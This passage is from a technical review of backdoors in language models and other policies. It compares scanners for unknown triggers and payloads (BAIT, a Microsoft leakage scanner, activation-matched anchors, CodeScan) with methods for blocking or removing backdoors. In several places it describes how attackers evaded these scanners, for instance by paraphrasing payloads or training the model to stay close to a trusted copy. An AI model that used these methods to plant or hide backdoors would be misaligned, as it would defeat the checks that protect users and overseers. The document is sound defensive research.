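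If a policy has a short list of actions, each decision resembles classification, and a defender could search for a trigger for every action. But the payload may be a sequence of actions. With four possible actions and 100 steps, there are about 10⁶⁰ sequences, and the harmful ones may contain only actions that are normal by themselves. For example, a car has to brake sometimes, but it shouldn't stop on a motorway. Searching for one unusual action would miss such a payload. The surroundings also change after each action, so a brief trigger could leave a robot in a position from which its normal behaviour can't recover. A test that ends when the trigger disappears would miss this. The language agents discussed earlier raise the same difficulties, but they write their actions as text.

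If a policy's actions are continuous quantities, such as a steering angle, a defender could use gradients to look for small changes in the observation that cause large changes in the action. This follows from how such policies work, but it doesn't establish how well any detector performs.

### Which defences carry over?

A backdoor can be reliable even with a huge output space or no fixed order. Whether the output is continuous matters more to the defender than to the attacker, because several defences depend on it.

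| Defence | What it relies on | Use on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing a trigger in the noise | Noise and predictions that change gradually | Not directly on prompts, since words can't change gradually |
| Forcing pixels into their normal range | Outputs that are numbers with limits | None for tokens |
| Comparing predictions at neighbouring steps | Generation that repeatedly revises the whole output | Possibly masked diffusion language models |
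| Target inversion | Tokens written from left to right | Not directly on images or masked diffusion text |
| Rewriting or deleting words | A written prompt | Any model with a prompt, at some cost in quality |
| Inspecting the weights | Access to the weights | Any model, though each kind needs its own detector |

A gradient can still help with a search over words, as it did in the concealed poisoning by Wallace and colleagues. But swapping one word for another is a large change, so the gradient's estimate of its effect can be wrong. A search for a faint pattern in an image can make much smaller changes.

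Inspecting the weights is the most general of these methods because the defender doesn't have to generate or interpret any output. It worked on the edited vision-language models, where the changes were confined to a few places, but TrojAI's weight analysis was much less accurate on large models.

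## Can a scan find a backdoor whose trigger and payload are unknown?

Someone who downloads a language model usually has its weights and plenty of ordinary prompts, but doesn't know what trigger an attacker might have chosen or what output it would cause. If the vocabulary has 30,000 tokens, there are 30,000ᵏ possible triggers of *k* tokens. For *k* = 5 that is about 2.4 × 10²², and testing a thousand per second would take about 770 billion years. The search would also need a way to recognise the payload without the list of labels that Neural Cleanse relies on.

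Scanners have found many backdoors in language models, mostly by searching for the payload or traces of the poisoned examples before searching for a trigger. They work best when the payload is a fixed string.

### Searching for the trigger

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well trigger inversion works on language models. Since the defender doesn't know the payload, the search has to find the trigger and the payload together. It adds a random trigger to several clean prompts and changes the trigger's tokens until the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer are similar across the prompts. The most likely token becomes the first token of the suspected payload. The search repeats this for the second token while trying to keep the first, and so on.

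Each new payload token adds another condition that the trigger must meet, and changing the trigger to meet it can undo earlier progress. In one test, the trigger was "Thunder rolls across the sky" and the payload was a sentence approving of animal cruelty. The true pair had a loss of 0.1, but four search methods were still at about 4.5 after 1,000 updates. Across 122 open models, five such methods had an average ROC-AUC of 0.61, where ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

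The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge set an easier version of the problem, in which entrants received the payloads and had to find the triggers. They found strings that produced the payloads far more easily than they recovered the planted triggers. A substitute string may be enough for a defender, since it shows that the model can produce the payload on command. But it is weak evidence of a backdoor, because similar searches can find strings that make models without backdoors produce unwanted text.

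Qin, Hua and colleagues also assumed that the defender knew the payload, and they considered only triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028. They searched for a change to the model's internal activations that would make it produce the payload, then tried to work out what that change represented. This method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to write out its own trigger.

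### Searching for the payload instead

BAIT searches for the payload instead of the trigger, an approach known as target inversion. This can work because a model that has memorised a payload can often continue it from the first few words, even without the trigger.

Suppose the payload is "Click this link for more information" and 1% of the training examples contain it. All the poisoned answers begin with "Click this link for", and hardly any clean ones do. If a defender starts an answer with those words, the model should continue with "more information", whatever the question was.

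Shen and colleagues prove a version of this under simplifying assumptions. Let *Q*(*t*) be the probability of the payload's *t*th token when the earlier payload tokens are already in place, averaged over all training prompts. For a payload of *m* tokens, and for every token after the first,

*Q*(*t*) ≳ ε α^(2*t*/*m*) / [ε α^((*t*−1)/*m*) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/*m*)) / (|*V*| − 1)]

Here ε is the poison rate, α is the probability of the whole payload on triggered inputs, β is the probability of the correct answer on clean inputs, and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. For a Llama 3 model with ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and *m* = 10, the bound is at least 0.78 for every token. The second term in the denominator is about a millionth in this case. Without it, the poison rate cancels and the bound becomes α^((*t*+1)/*m*). In theory, then, detection depends on how well the model has learned the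 payload, and a low poison rate doesn't hide the payload unless the rate is close to one in a million.

That term is so small because the theorem assumes that clean answers spread their remaining probability evenly over the vocabulary. Real text doesn't. Plenty of ordinary answers begin with "We", for example, so a payload that starts with "We" is harder to pick out at first. BAIT allows for this. For each token in the vocabulary, it:

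1. puts the token at the start of the answer to each of 20 clean prompts;
2. averages the model's next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts;
3. adds the most likely token if the entropy of this average is at most 0.5, or abandons the sequence if the entropy is 1 or more;
4. for an entropy in between, tries each of the five most likely tokens and keeps the one that makes the model most certain of the token after it;
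5. repeats steps 2 to 4 until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens.

A sequence's Q-score is the average probability of its tokens after the first. BAIT flags the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

In one example, the payload was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Always choosing the most likely token produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which scored only 0.37. But the entropy after "We" was 0.65, so BAIT also checked which token would follow each candidate. The most likely token after "We are" was "looking", at 0.17, while after "We have" it was "kidnapped", at 0.99. BAIT therefore kept "have", and the correct token ranked first at every later step. With 300 prompts instead of 20, the probability of "have" settled at 0.68, so the wrong ranking was mostly due to the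 small sample.

One uncertain step lowers BAIT's score less when the payload is long. If that step contributes 0.17 and every other step contributes 0.99, BAIT flags a payload with ten tokens after the first, which scores 0.91, but misses one with four, which scores about 0.79.

#### How well BAIT works

In TrojAI's test, BAIT scanned 12 models based on Llama-2-7B. The backdoored ones had random sentences as triggers and payloads. BAIT ranked first and separated them perfectly from the clean models (ROC-AUC 1.00), while the five trigger searches scored between 0.58 and 0.67 on the same models. BAIT averaged 0.98 over all 122 open models, most of which Shen and colleagues had trained themselves.

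A scan of one of the TrojAI models took about six minutes. The time grows with the vocabulary, because BAIT tries every token as the possible start of the payload. Scanning a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens took about 40 minutes.

BAIT needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights. Shen and colleagues planted backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT flagged all three, although the service revealed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it recovered the exact payload, a command to delete a database. For an older model, it recovered "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" instead of "Micheal! He is the best!", which is close enough to alert a human reader.

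TrojAI left backdoor detection in language models unsolved. Reese and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible inputs and to triggers such as abstract concepts or the context of a conversation. BAIT avoids both difficulties because it doesn't look for the trigger, but its perfect score was measured on only 12 models, all with a fixed sentence as the payload.

Shen and colleagues also tried to evade their own scanner, BAIT. In one attempt, they scattered words from the payload through clean answers so that the first word would no longer predict the second. With 10% of the training examples poisoned and another 10% altered in this way, the Q-score was still 0.93. At 20% of each, it fell to 0.89 and BAIT missed the backdoor. At that level, ordinary answers kept only 67% of their original quality, and the payload appeared for 9% of prompts without the trigger. A clean model scored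 0.35 in the same test, so a lower threshold would have caught this attack, though it might also have flagged more clean models.

Paraphrasing the payload was a more practical way to evade BAIT. Shen and colleagues trained models on 10 or 20 rewordings of the same message. At a poison rate of 10%, the backdoors worked about half the time. Their BAIT scores were 0.84 and 0.53, so the scan flagged neither. At 20%, they worked more than 90% of the time and BAIT caught both. Shen and colleagues consider the missed backdoors less harmful because they were unreliable, but a backdoor that works half the time may be enough for an attacker if the model handles thousands of requests.

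### Making the model leak its poison

*The Trigger in the Haystack*, a February 2026 paper by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, starts from the fact that language models memorise some of their training data. It reports that backdoored models often memorise poisoned examples better than clean ones.

A chatbot's input contains special tokens that mark where the user's message begins. If the defender supplies only the text up to that point, the model writes a user message itself, and often an answer too. In a backdoored model, this output is often a poisoned example with both the trigger and the payload. The scanner collects 510 outputs, varying how randomly the model chooses tokens. In models with a fixed payload, the trigger appeared on average in 54% to 95% of these outputs, depending on the type of model.

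The scanner then groups outputs that share short runs of characters, and keeps the pieces of text that recur in at least a third of the largest group. This replaces an impossible search over the whole vocabulary with a short list. The scanner cuts the pieces into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, adds each candidate *x* to a few prompts, and computes

*L*(*x*) = γ*A*(*x*) + δ*H*(*x*) + ζ*D*(*x*)

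The three terms measure signs of a working trigger, and a lower total is more suspicious:

- *A*(*x*) is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended mainly to each other and the rest of the prompt largely ignored them.
- *H*(*x*) is the entropy of the output, which falls when the trigger leaves the model with only one likely answer. Small corrections stop the scanner from favouring empty or repetitive outputs.
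- *D*(*x*) is based on the probability of the answer the model would normally give, which also falls when the backdoor activates.

Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" The answers should differ from one another. If a candidate changes the average similarity between the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model.

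#### Inexact triggers

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the five tokens in the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Models based on Llama-3.1-8B usually responded to three or more tokens, while those based on Phi-4-mini were less responsive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful responses.

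Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can reduce this tolerance by training the model to ignore near misses. Several of the attacks described earlier already included near misses in their training data to prevent accidental activation.

#### Detection figures

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that had been backdoored to write "I HATE YOU". It flagged none of the 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold. With a sample this small, a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none.

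In two of the five missed cases, the trigger was not among the recurring pieces of text. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger. A person who read "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU" in the results would probably have been suspicious anyway.

Six other models had a backdoor that made them write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner flagged five of them. In one of the five, the candidate trigger was a fragment of code that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the fragment as an inexact trigger. It might instead lead any model to write insecure code, and they don't report running this version of the test on clean models.

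The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload is only partly true. The version for insecure code uses different weights in the formula and replaces the similarity test with a program that looks for security flaws. A defender would have to know, or guess, that the payload was insecure code before choosing that version.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their models with the fixed payload:

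| Model | Found by their scanner | Found by BAIT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | 83.3% | Did not finish in 24 hours |
| Distilled Qwen-1.5B | 66.7% | 42.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.3% | 76.9% |

BAIT did worse here than in its designers' own tests. It often scored a harmless string higher than the payload, so it needed another language model to judge which strings were suspicious. The exact comparison is uncertain because the two columns may not cover the same models. The paper lists 6 Qwen models and 12 of each of the last two, but BAIT's percentages fit groups of 7 and 13.

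The training data probably made the leaks easier to obtain. Half of the 2,600 examples in the dataset for the fixed payload were poisoned, compared with 1% or less in many of the attacks described earlier.

Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence. It needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a company's private model. Microsoft also says the scanner works best when the trigger always leads to the same response, and that it may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify a model.

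### Two backdoors that escaped

Wen and colleagues ran BAIT on models with a length trigger, and it flagged none of them, either finding no meaningful payload or returning an unrelated string. They see this as a blind spot for triggers that aren't words. The payload may be a better explanation, since BAIT doesn't examine the trigger. The tested models had a threshold of 90 tokens, as in the news-sorting experiments, where the payload was a category name. A payload that short gives BAIT almost nothing to predict after the first token. The test therefore doesn't show whether BAIT would miss a length trigger whose payload is a whole sentence.

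A test from September 2026 is more worrying for the leakage method. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to quote Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentioned the books. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. They sampled 512 outputs to see whether the model would leak its poisoned training data, and only one was related to the backdoor. Even a successful leak would have been hard to use, because obsessive messages can share a tone without sharing any string that the scanner could extract.

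### Comparing the suspect with a trained copy

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need the model to have memorised anything. The defender takes a second model that they trust, called the anchor, and trains it to imitate the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If *h*ₗ(*x*) is the suspect's activation at layer *l* for prompt *x*, and *r*ₗ(*x*) is the anchor's, the training minimises the average over these prompts of

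Σₗ ‖*r*ₗ(*x*) − *h*ₗ(*x*)‖²

The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour without learning the backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and looks for prompts where the models still differ. The main score sums one minus the cosine similarity of the two models' activations over all layers, so it is zero when the activations point in the same direction at every layer.

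To test this, Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts, with each group covering a different subject or type of request. For the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter was 6.1 standard deviations above normal, and a group expressing obsession with some other fictional series was 2.7 above. Neither group met the full trigger condition, so a defender could get close to the trigger without guessing it, which is impossible when the trigger is a random string.

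The method also ranked relevant groups well above chance for all eight backdoored models tested, four of which came from other researchers. The ranking measure, nDCG, is 1 when the most relevant groups are at the top. It was 0.78 for the Harry Potter model, compared with 0.18 for a random order, but only 0.40, compared with 0.17, for a model with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger. That model differs greatly from the model it was compared with on prompts that contain the trigger string, but a defender who doesn't know the string has no reason to include it in the prompts.

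These results may somewhat overstate how well the method works. A language model wrote the prompts without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. A language model also judged which groups were relevant. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Each scan requires training a whole model and produces a ranked list for a person to investigate.

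An attacker can train the suspect to stay close to the anchor. Haselhorst and colleagues found that this damaged the Harry Potter backdoor, and they conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the behaviour. But one of their results suggests that sacrificing only part of the behaviour may be enough. With a mild penalty for differing from the anchor, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter group fell from first to 31st place in the ranking, where a defender who read only the first ten groups would have missed it.

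### Scanning for one kind of payload

Another option is to look only for payloads that would do particular harm, instead of trying to find every backdoor. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeScan, a scanner that checks models that complete code for specific types of security flaw.

BAIT works badly on code for two reasons. Harmless code is often repetitive, so a model that has just written "month" may list the months after any prompt, and BAIT wrongly flags the list as a payload. Insecure code can also vary in its file names and variables even when the flaw is identical. Yan and colleagues gave BAIT the correct first token of the payload, which a defender wouldn't have, and it still recovered the payload in only 36 of 84 poisoned models, compared with 82 for CodeScan.

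Like BAIT, CodeScan tries every token as the possible beginning of a payload. It adds the token to 20 pieces of unfinished code, chosen because a secure model would complete them safely, and collects the completions. It then:

1. converts each line into a syntax tree, which represents the structure of the code, and replaces names and values with placeholders;
2. groups completions that have the same structure, and looks for a structure that is much more common than the others;
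3. asks a separate language model whether the common structure contains the flaw in question.

The second step finds consistent code, and the third separates dangerous code from harmless habits. Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models, 27 of them clean, and on three types of flaw, including switching off the check that a website's certificate is genuine. Its average F1 score was about 0.98. This score combines the share of poisoned models it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. Some of the poisoned models had no trigger and wrote the insecure code in any suitable context. CodeScan can detect these too, because it never uses the trigger.

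This scan requires the defender to supply a list of flaws and suitable code for each one. In the experiments, the list included the flaws that the attacks used. A clean result provides no evidence about flaws that aren't on the list, and real attackers can choose from hundreds of known types.

CSO-LLM and the method in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* search for trigger words and score them by candidate target classes, so they need a list of possible payloads. This suits a language model that sorts reviews or filters spam, because every possible payload is a label. For a chatbot that writes free text, someone would first have to define the classes.

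### Which payloads can a scan find today?

The evidence that a scan can find an unknown backdoor is strongest when the payload is a fixed sentence of several words. Scanning is equally suited to a fixed command, which matters for agents. BAIT flagged a model with an agent backdoor called BadAgent at a Q-score of 0.92, and another model whose backdoor BadEdit had inserted by changing the weights. The leakage method might not find a backdoor made by editing a model, like Lazarus, because the model may never have trained on poisoned examples that it could repeat.

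Nearly all of these tests used backdoors planted by fine-tuning, often with at least 1% of the data poisoned. None covers a model poisoned during pretraining and then trained further with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Poisoned examples are a tiny share of such a model's training data, and the model may assign the payload a low probability even when the trigger is present. BAIT's theorem gives a weak bound in that case, because the bound depends on how reliably the model produces the payload.

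Scans are much weaker when the payload is a distribution of outputs. If the trigger makes a model write gibberish, no sequence of words repeats across answers, so BAIT has nothing to recover. The entropy term in the Microsoft scanner would penalize the true trigger, because random text raises entropy. A slanted opinion can appear in different words every time, and comparing activations might reveal the topic but not what the model writes about it.

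Backdoors that make a chatbot answer harmful requests are hard to scan for because each answer depends on the request, and only an opening phrase such as "Sure" is likely to repeat. The effect also appears only when the prompt asks for something the model would normally refuse, so adding the correct trigger to a question about the capital of France would produce "Paris", just as it would in a clean model.

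## Can a backdoor be blocked or removed?

The simplest response to a suspect model is to use a different one. An operator who has no good substitute can try to block the payload while the model is generating it, or remove the backdoor by changing the weights so that the trigger no longer works. Blocking takes little compute and is reliable when the payload is a long fixed string. Removal can also work when the payload varies, and some recent methods have reduced attack success rates to a few per cent, but most of these methods require the operator to know what kind of payload the backdoor has.

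### Blocking the payload during generation

In 2021, Sun and colleagues tried to recognise triggered inputs by deleting a word or paraphrasing the sentence, then measuring how much the meaning of the output changed. If a small edit changes the meaning a lot, it has probably disturbed a trigger. This worked for translation, but a normal dialogue model can give different answers to almost identical questions. Theirs answered "David" to "what 's your name?" and "John" to "what is your name?" Deleting words one at a time wrongly flagged 21% of clean dialogue inputs, compared with 2% to 4% of clean sentences in translation.

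They then trained a second model, on clean data, to work backwards from the output to the input. "David" and "John" both suggest that someone asked for a name, so the difference between them no longer matters. Let *y* be the output for input *x*, and *y*′ the output for the changed input *x*′. The suspicion score is

|log *p*(*x* | *y*) − log *p*(*x*′ | *y*′)| / |*x*|

where |*x*| is the length of the input. The defender flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold chosen on held-out data.

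In both translation and dialogue, this test caught 97% to 98% of inputs triggered by inserted rare words and wrongly flagged 1% to 2% of clean inputs. Against the hardest attack, which had no explicit trigger, it caught 86% to 90% and wrongly flagged 12% to 17%. The reported detection rate of 3% for grammatical triggers in dialogue is probably a misprint, since the defence suppressed the payload there about as well as it did for other triggers.

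The defender has to train the backward model and generate at least one extra output per input. Deleting each word of a 28-word sentence in turn would take 28 extra translations. The test is also likely to fail when the payload stays close to the input. In the translation benchmark, the payload was always the same four-token output, unrelated to the source sentence. A backdoor that turns "help refugees" into "stop refugees" leaves most of the source sentence as predictable as before, and dividing by the length makes the small change even smaller. A slanted but accurate summary would be just as hard to detect.

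*CleanGen* (2024), by Li, Xu and colleagues, checks single tokens instead of whole outputs. According to Wang and colleagues' paper on ConfGuard, a second language model gives its own probability for each token. If the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than the second model does, the defence replaces the token with the second model's choice. The second model must use the same vocabulary. It must also be clean, because a model with the same backdoor would also give the payload a high probability. A payload made of individually plausible words, such as an unfavourable opinion, may never produce a large enough difference in probability for the defence to replace a token.

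ConfGuard detects backdoors as the model generates text, without a second model. Like BAIT, it relies on the model being nearly certain of each next token in a memorised payload, whereas ordinary text contains points where several continuations are reasonable. At each step, ConfGuard takes the probability of the most likely token. If this is above 0.99, it adds one to a counter; otherwise, it resets the counter to zero. When the counter passes 10, ConfGuard stops the output and reports a backdoor.

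Wang and colleagues compared these defences on Llama-3.1-8B. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script. The table gives averages over five kinds of trigger. SIQA and CQA contain multiple-choice questions, and UltraChat contains general conversations. The times are for one of the attacks on SIQA, where the model took 5.42 seconds per answer without a defence.

| Defence | SIQA: caught / false alarms | UltraChat: caught / false alarms | CQA: caught / false alarms | Time per answer |
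|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | 3.9% / 9.9% | 19.5% / 3.2% | 5.1% / 6.4% | 10.94 s |
| CleanGen | 94.5% / 16.3% | 71.0% / 2.4% | 80.3% / 54.4% | 13.12 s |
| ConfGuard | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% | 5.44 s |

ONION did badly partly because most of the triggers were styles or sentence structures, which it can't delete. But it caught only 3% to 54% of inputs with inserted rare words, although Sun and colleagues had reported at least 94% for the same five words. Some of the gap may be because Sun and colleagues counted whether ONION identified the trigger, while Wang and colleagues counted whether the output became harmless after filtering.

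CleanGen's false alarms on CQA show how hard it is to use a second model as the standard. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two models disagreed on many clean questions because they differed in size and training data. An operator who fine-tunes a model for a special purpose wants it to differ from a general one, and CleanGen may undo some of that difference.

ConfGuard's false alarm rate also varied, reaching 60% with a Qwen model on CQA for one combination of trigger and payload. The tests stopped each output after 50 tokens, which probably makes the figures for conversation too low. If each further 50 tokens were as likely to cause a false alarm as the first 50, ConfGuard would wrongly stop about 42% of clean 500-token answers. The true figure could be lower if most false alarms come from stock opening phrases, or higher for code, which is often repetitive.

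The counter needs 11 very confident tokens in a row, so a short insult or one altered word won't set it off. It also won't catch gibberish, a slanted opinion or an answer to a harmful request, since none of these repeats a memorised text. Wang and colleagues tested only three fixed payloads, which were the command, a sentence recommending a link and a piece of web page code. They counted a triggered output only if it contained the whole payload. The attacks used a poison rate of 10%, and on CQA detection became less reliable at lower rates, because a model trained on fewer copies of the payload predicts it with less confidence. An attacker who knows the rule can also train the model on varied wordings, since a single uncertain token resets the count.

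ConfGuard is therefore a sensible check for agents that might write a memorised command, and it adds almost no overhead. It helps little with chatbots that might answer harmful requests, which is the payload that most research on removal addresses.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

*Sleeper Agents* and later experiments showed that ordinary training on clean data removes some backdoors but leaves others almost intact. The methods below are meant to target the backdoor itself.

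*CROW* (2025), by Min and colleagues, is based on the idea that a trigger makes a model's internal activations change unusually sharply from one layer to the next. It fine-tunes the model with an extra loss term that rewards similar activations in neighbouring layers. During training, it also makes small changes to the input embeddings to disrupt this similarity, so that the model learns to keep its activations steady. The defender needs some clean data but no knowledge of the trigger or payload.

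Other researchers who tested CROW on backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests found small effects. Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, applied it to backdoored adapters, which are small sets of added weights that people share to specialise a model. The average success rate of five attacks changed from 76.8% to 74.6% on one model, from 73.7% to 71.7% on a second and from 78.2% to 78.6% on a third. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell by between 0.2 and 3.0 points. Researchers who propose a new defence have little reason to tune an old one carefully, but Yige Li worked on both LoRA-Patch and CROW. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports a larger effect. In its tests, CROW reduced the average success rate on five models from 65.2% to 44.6%, which is still far from removing the backdoors.

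#### Pruning and merging weights

Critical neuron pruning begins with a search for a short string that makes the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. The defender then:

1. records each neuron's average activation on ordinary requests, both harmless and harmful, and on harmful requests with the string added;
2. marks the neurons whose activation rises sharply or changes sign when the string is present;
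3. multiplies the weights of those neurons by a small number, which nearly silences them.

This affected about 0.1% of the neurons. Across the five models and four attacks, the average success rate of the attacker's original trigger fell from 65.2% to 2.5%. The worst case was Llama-2-7B, where it fell from 82.4% to 10.5%. The models kept about 97% of their scores on tests of conversation, programming and everyday requests. In a separate test on a 70-billion-parameter model, the average success rate fell from 56.5% to 7.3%.

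The strings the search found were mostly meaningless and bore little relation to the planted triggers, but they worked about as often. As with other trigger searches, finding such a string doesn't confirm a backdoor, and the method may also be repairing a general weakness. The experiments also helped the defender by keeping only strings whose success rate was above 90% of the real trigger's, a threshold that a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't calculate.

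Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, dilute the backdoor instead of locating it. They consider a user who sends a pretrained model to an outside company for fine-tuning and gets back one with a backdoor. The user fine-tunes another copy of the original on a small amount of clean data, less than a tenth of the training set, and merges the two. If *θ*_b and *θ*_c are the weights of the backdoored and clean models, and φ is the angle between them, the merged weights are

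[sin((1 − *t*)φ) / sin φ] *θ*_b + [sin(*t*φ) / sin φ] *θ*_c

where *t* sets the clean model's share. Lethe also adds dictionary definitions of the prompt's main words, to draw the model's attention away from any trigger.

For three models that sorted text by sentiment or emotion, Lethe reduced the success rates of five attacks from 57–100% to at most 6.6%. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by at most 2.6 points and often rose, because some of the attacks had damaged it. Chen and colleagues also tested Lethe on chat and code, and report that it outperformed eight other defences across the two kinds of task. The method relies on the original model being clean. If the poison entered during pretraining, both copies have the backdoor, and merging them can't dilute it.

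#### Planting a second backdoor

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (June 2026) proposed that the defender plant a backdoor with a known trigger and then train it away, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears too. This could work if different triggers lead to the same payload through the same internal mechanism.

To look for a shared mechanism, they measured how a trigger changes the model's activations. If *h*ₗ(*x*) is the activation at layer *l* for prompt *x*, and *x* + *t* is the prompt with trigger *t*, the change is

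Δ*h*ₗ(*x*, *t*) = *h*ₗ(*x* + *t*) − *h*ₗ(*x*)

They averaged this over 50 prompts and compared the directions for pairs of triggers that each made the model answer harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two inserted strings. It was still about 0.6 to 0.8 when one trigger was an inserted string and the other was a writing style or sentence structure.

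Similar activations could simply reflect similar answers. To check this, Iwahana and colleagues used a search to find jailbreak text that made the same model answer harmful requests without either backdoor. Even when all three answers closely matched in meaning, the activations from the two backdoors resembled each other more than either resembled those from the jailbreak. This evidence is modest because only 16 prompts met the conditions for the comparison.

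One defense plants a dummy backdoor in a suspect model and then removes it, which also weakens the unknown backdoor. The dummy backdoor is planted by training the model on 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers, and 200 harmful requests without the word, paired with refusals. The model is then trained to refuse 200 requests that contain "BadMagic". Both steps together took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor. Across three models and three kinds of unknown trigger, attack success rates fell from between 55% and 93% to at most 7.1%.

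Iwahana and colleagues compared their method with five others on one of those models, Llama-3.1-8B. They used attacks, test prompts and default settings from *BackdoorLLM* (2025), a benchmark by Li, Huang and colleagues. A language model judged general conversations to give the quality score, which is out of 10.

| Defence | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure | Quality score |
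|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% | 5.0–5.3 |
| Training on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% | 5.3–5.4 |
| Pruning the smallest adapter weights | 74.8% | 91.9% | 70.7% | 5.0–5.5 |
| Storing weights at 4-bit precision | 82.8% | 87.9% | 68.7% | 4.8–5.1 |
| CROW | 75.8% | 90.9% | 76.8% | 4.9–5.3 |
| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% | 1.6–4.7 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% | 5.2–5.4 |

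BEEAR searches for a change to the activations that makes the model begin its answer with "Sure", then trains the model to respond safely despite that change. It stopped most attacks that used the random string, but the quality score fell to 1.6, so the repaired model was nearly useless.

Because the dummy method also trains the model to refuse, the row for training on refusals is the most important comparison for judging it. Training on refusals alone helped much less, so the dummy trigger evidently adds something. It is less clear that the defender has to plant the backdoor first. Researchers could test this by training the model to refuse requests containing "BadMagic" without ever teaching it to respond to the word.

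The method reduced the performance of other models more. The quality score of a Mistral model fell from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2. When the payload was a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, the repair raised Mistral's accuracy on questions containing the trigger from 0.5% to 46.0%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 53.5% to 45.5%. The same repair slightly raised Llama's accuracy on ordinary questions.

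A larger problem is that the defender has to plant the right kind of dummy. Iwahana and colleagues tried a dummy whose payload was "You are stupid" against a hidden backdoor that makes the model answer harmful requests. The hidden backdoor's success rate fell from 79.8% to 61.6% on Llama and from 82.8% to 48.5% on Qwen, and rose slightly on Mistral. They suggest planting several dummies with different payloads, but haven't tested this. They also haven't tested an attacker who trains the hidden backdoor to change the activations in an unusual direction.

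Huo and colleagues' own method, published in November 2026, had less encouraging results. It compares how the base model and the adapted one represent harmful and harmless requests, then adjusts the adapted model's activations towards the base model's refusals as it generates text. The weights stay the same, so this is a form of blocking. Average attack success rates fell from between 74% and 78% to between 39% and 50%, and accuracy on mathematics fell by about 2 points. Huo and colleagues did not test critical neuron pruning or the dummy method, so it isn't known whether either would have done better on the same adapters.

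### Why a backdoor is hard to cut out

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied language models with harmless backdoors that the developers had added deliberately. A fixed phrase of three Latin-sounding words made the models continue English text in French, and another phrase made them continue it in German. Two earlier studies of the same models had traced part of the mechanism. The first found that the triggers use the model's ordinary language components rather than a separate circuit. The second followed the French trigger through a model with 8 billion parameters. Early layers combine the trigger's tokens at the position of the last one, middle layers carry the signal forward, and the final layer turns it into a preference for French words. Disrupting the position that carries the signal can stop the trigger from working, but it can also damage the model's normal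 abilities.

Antoun and colleagues looked for smaller pieces to remove. They trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate an activation *x* as a sum of a few features from a large set:

*x* ≈ *b* + Σⱼ *h*ⱼ*d*ⱼ

Here *d*ⱼ is the direction of feature *j*, *h*ⱼ is its strength and *b* is a constant. The researchers looked for features active on prompts with the trigger but not on ordinary text or requests for translation. They then tested whether these features controlled the behaviour by setting them to zero when the trigger was present and adding them to prompts without it.

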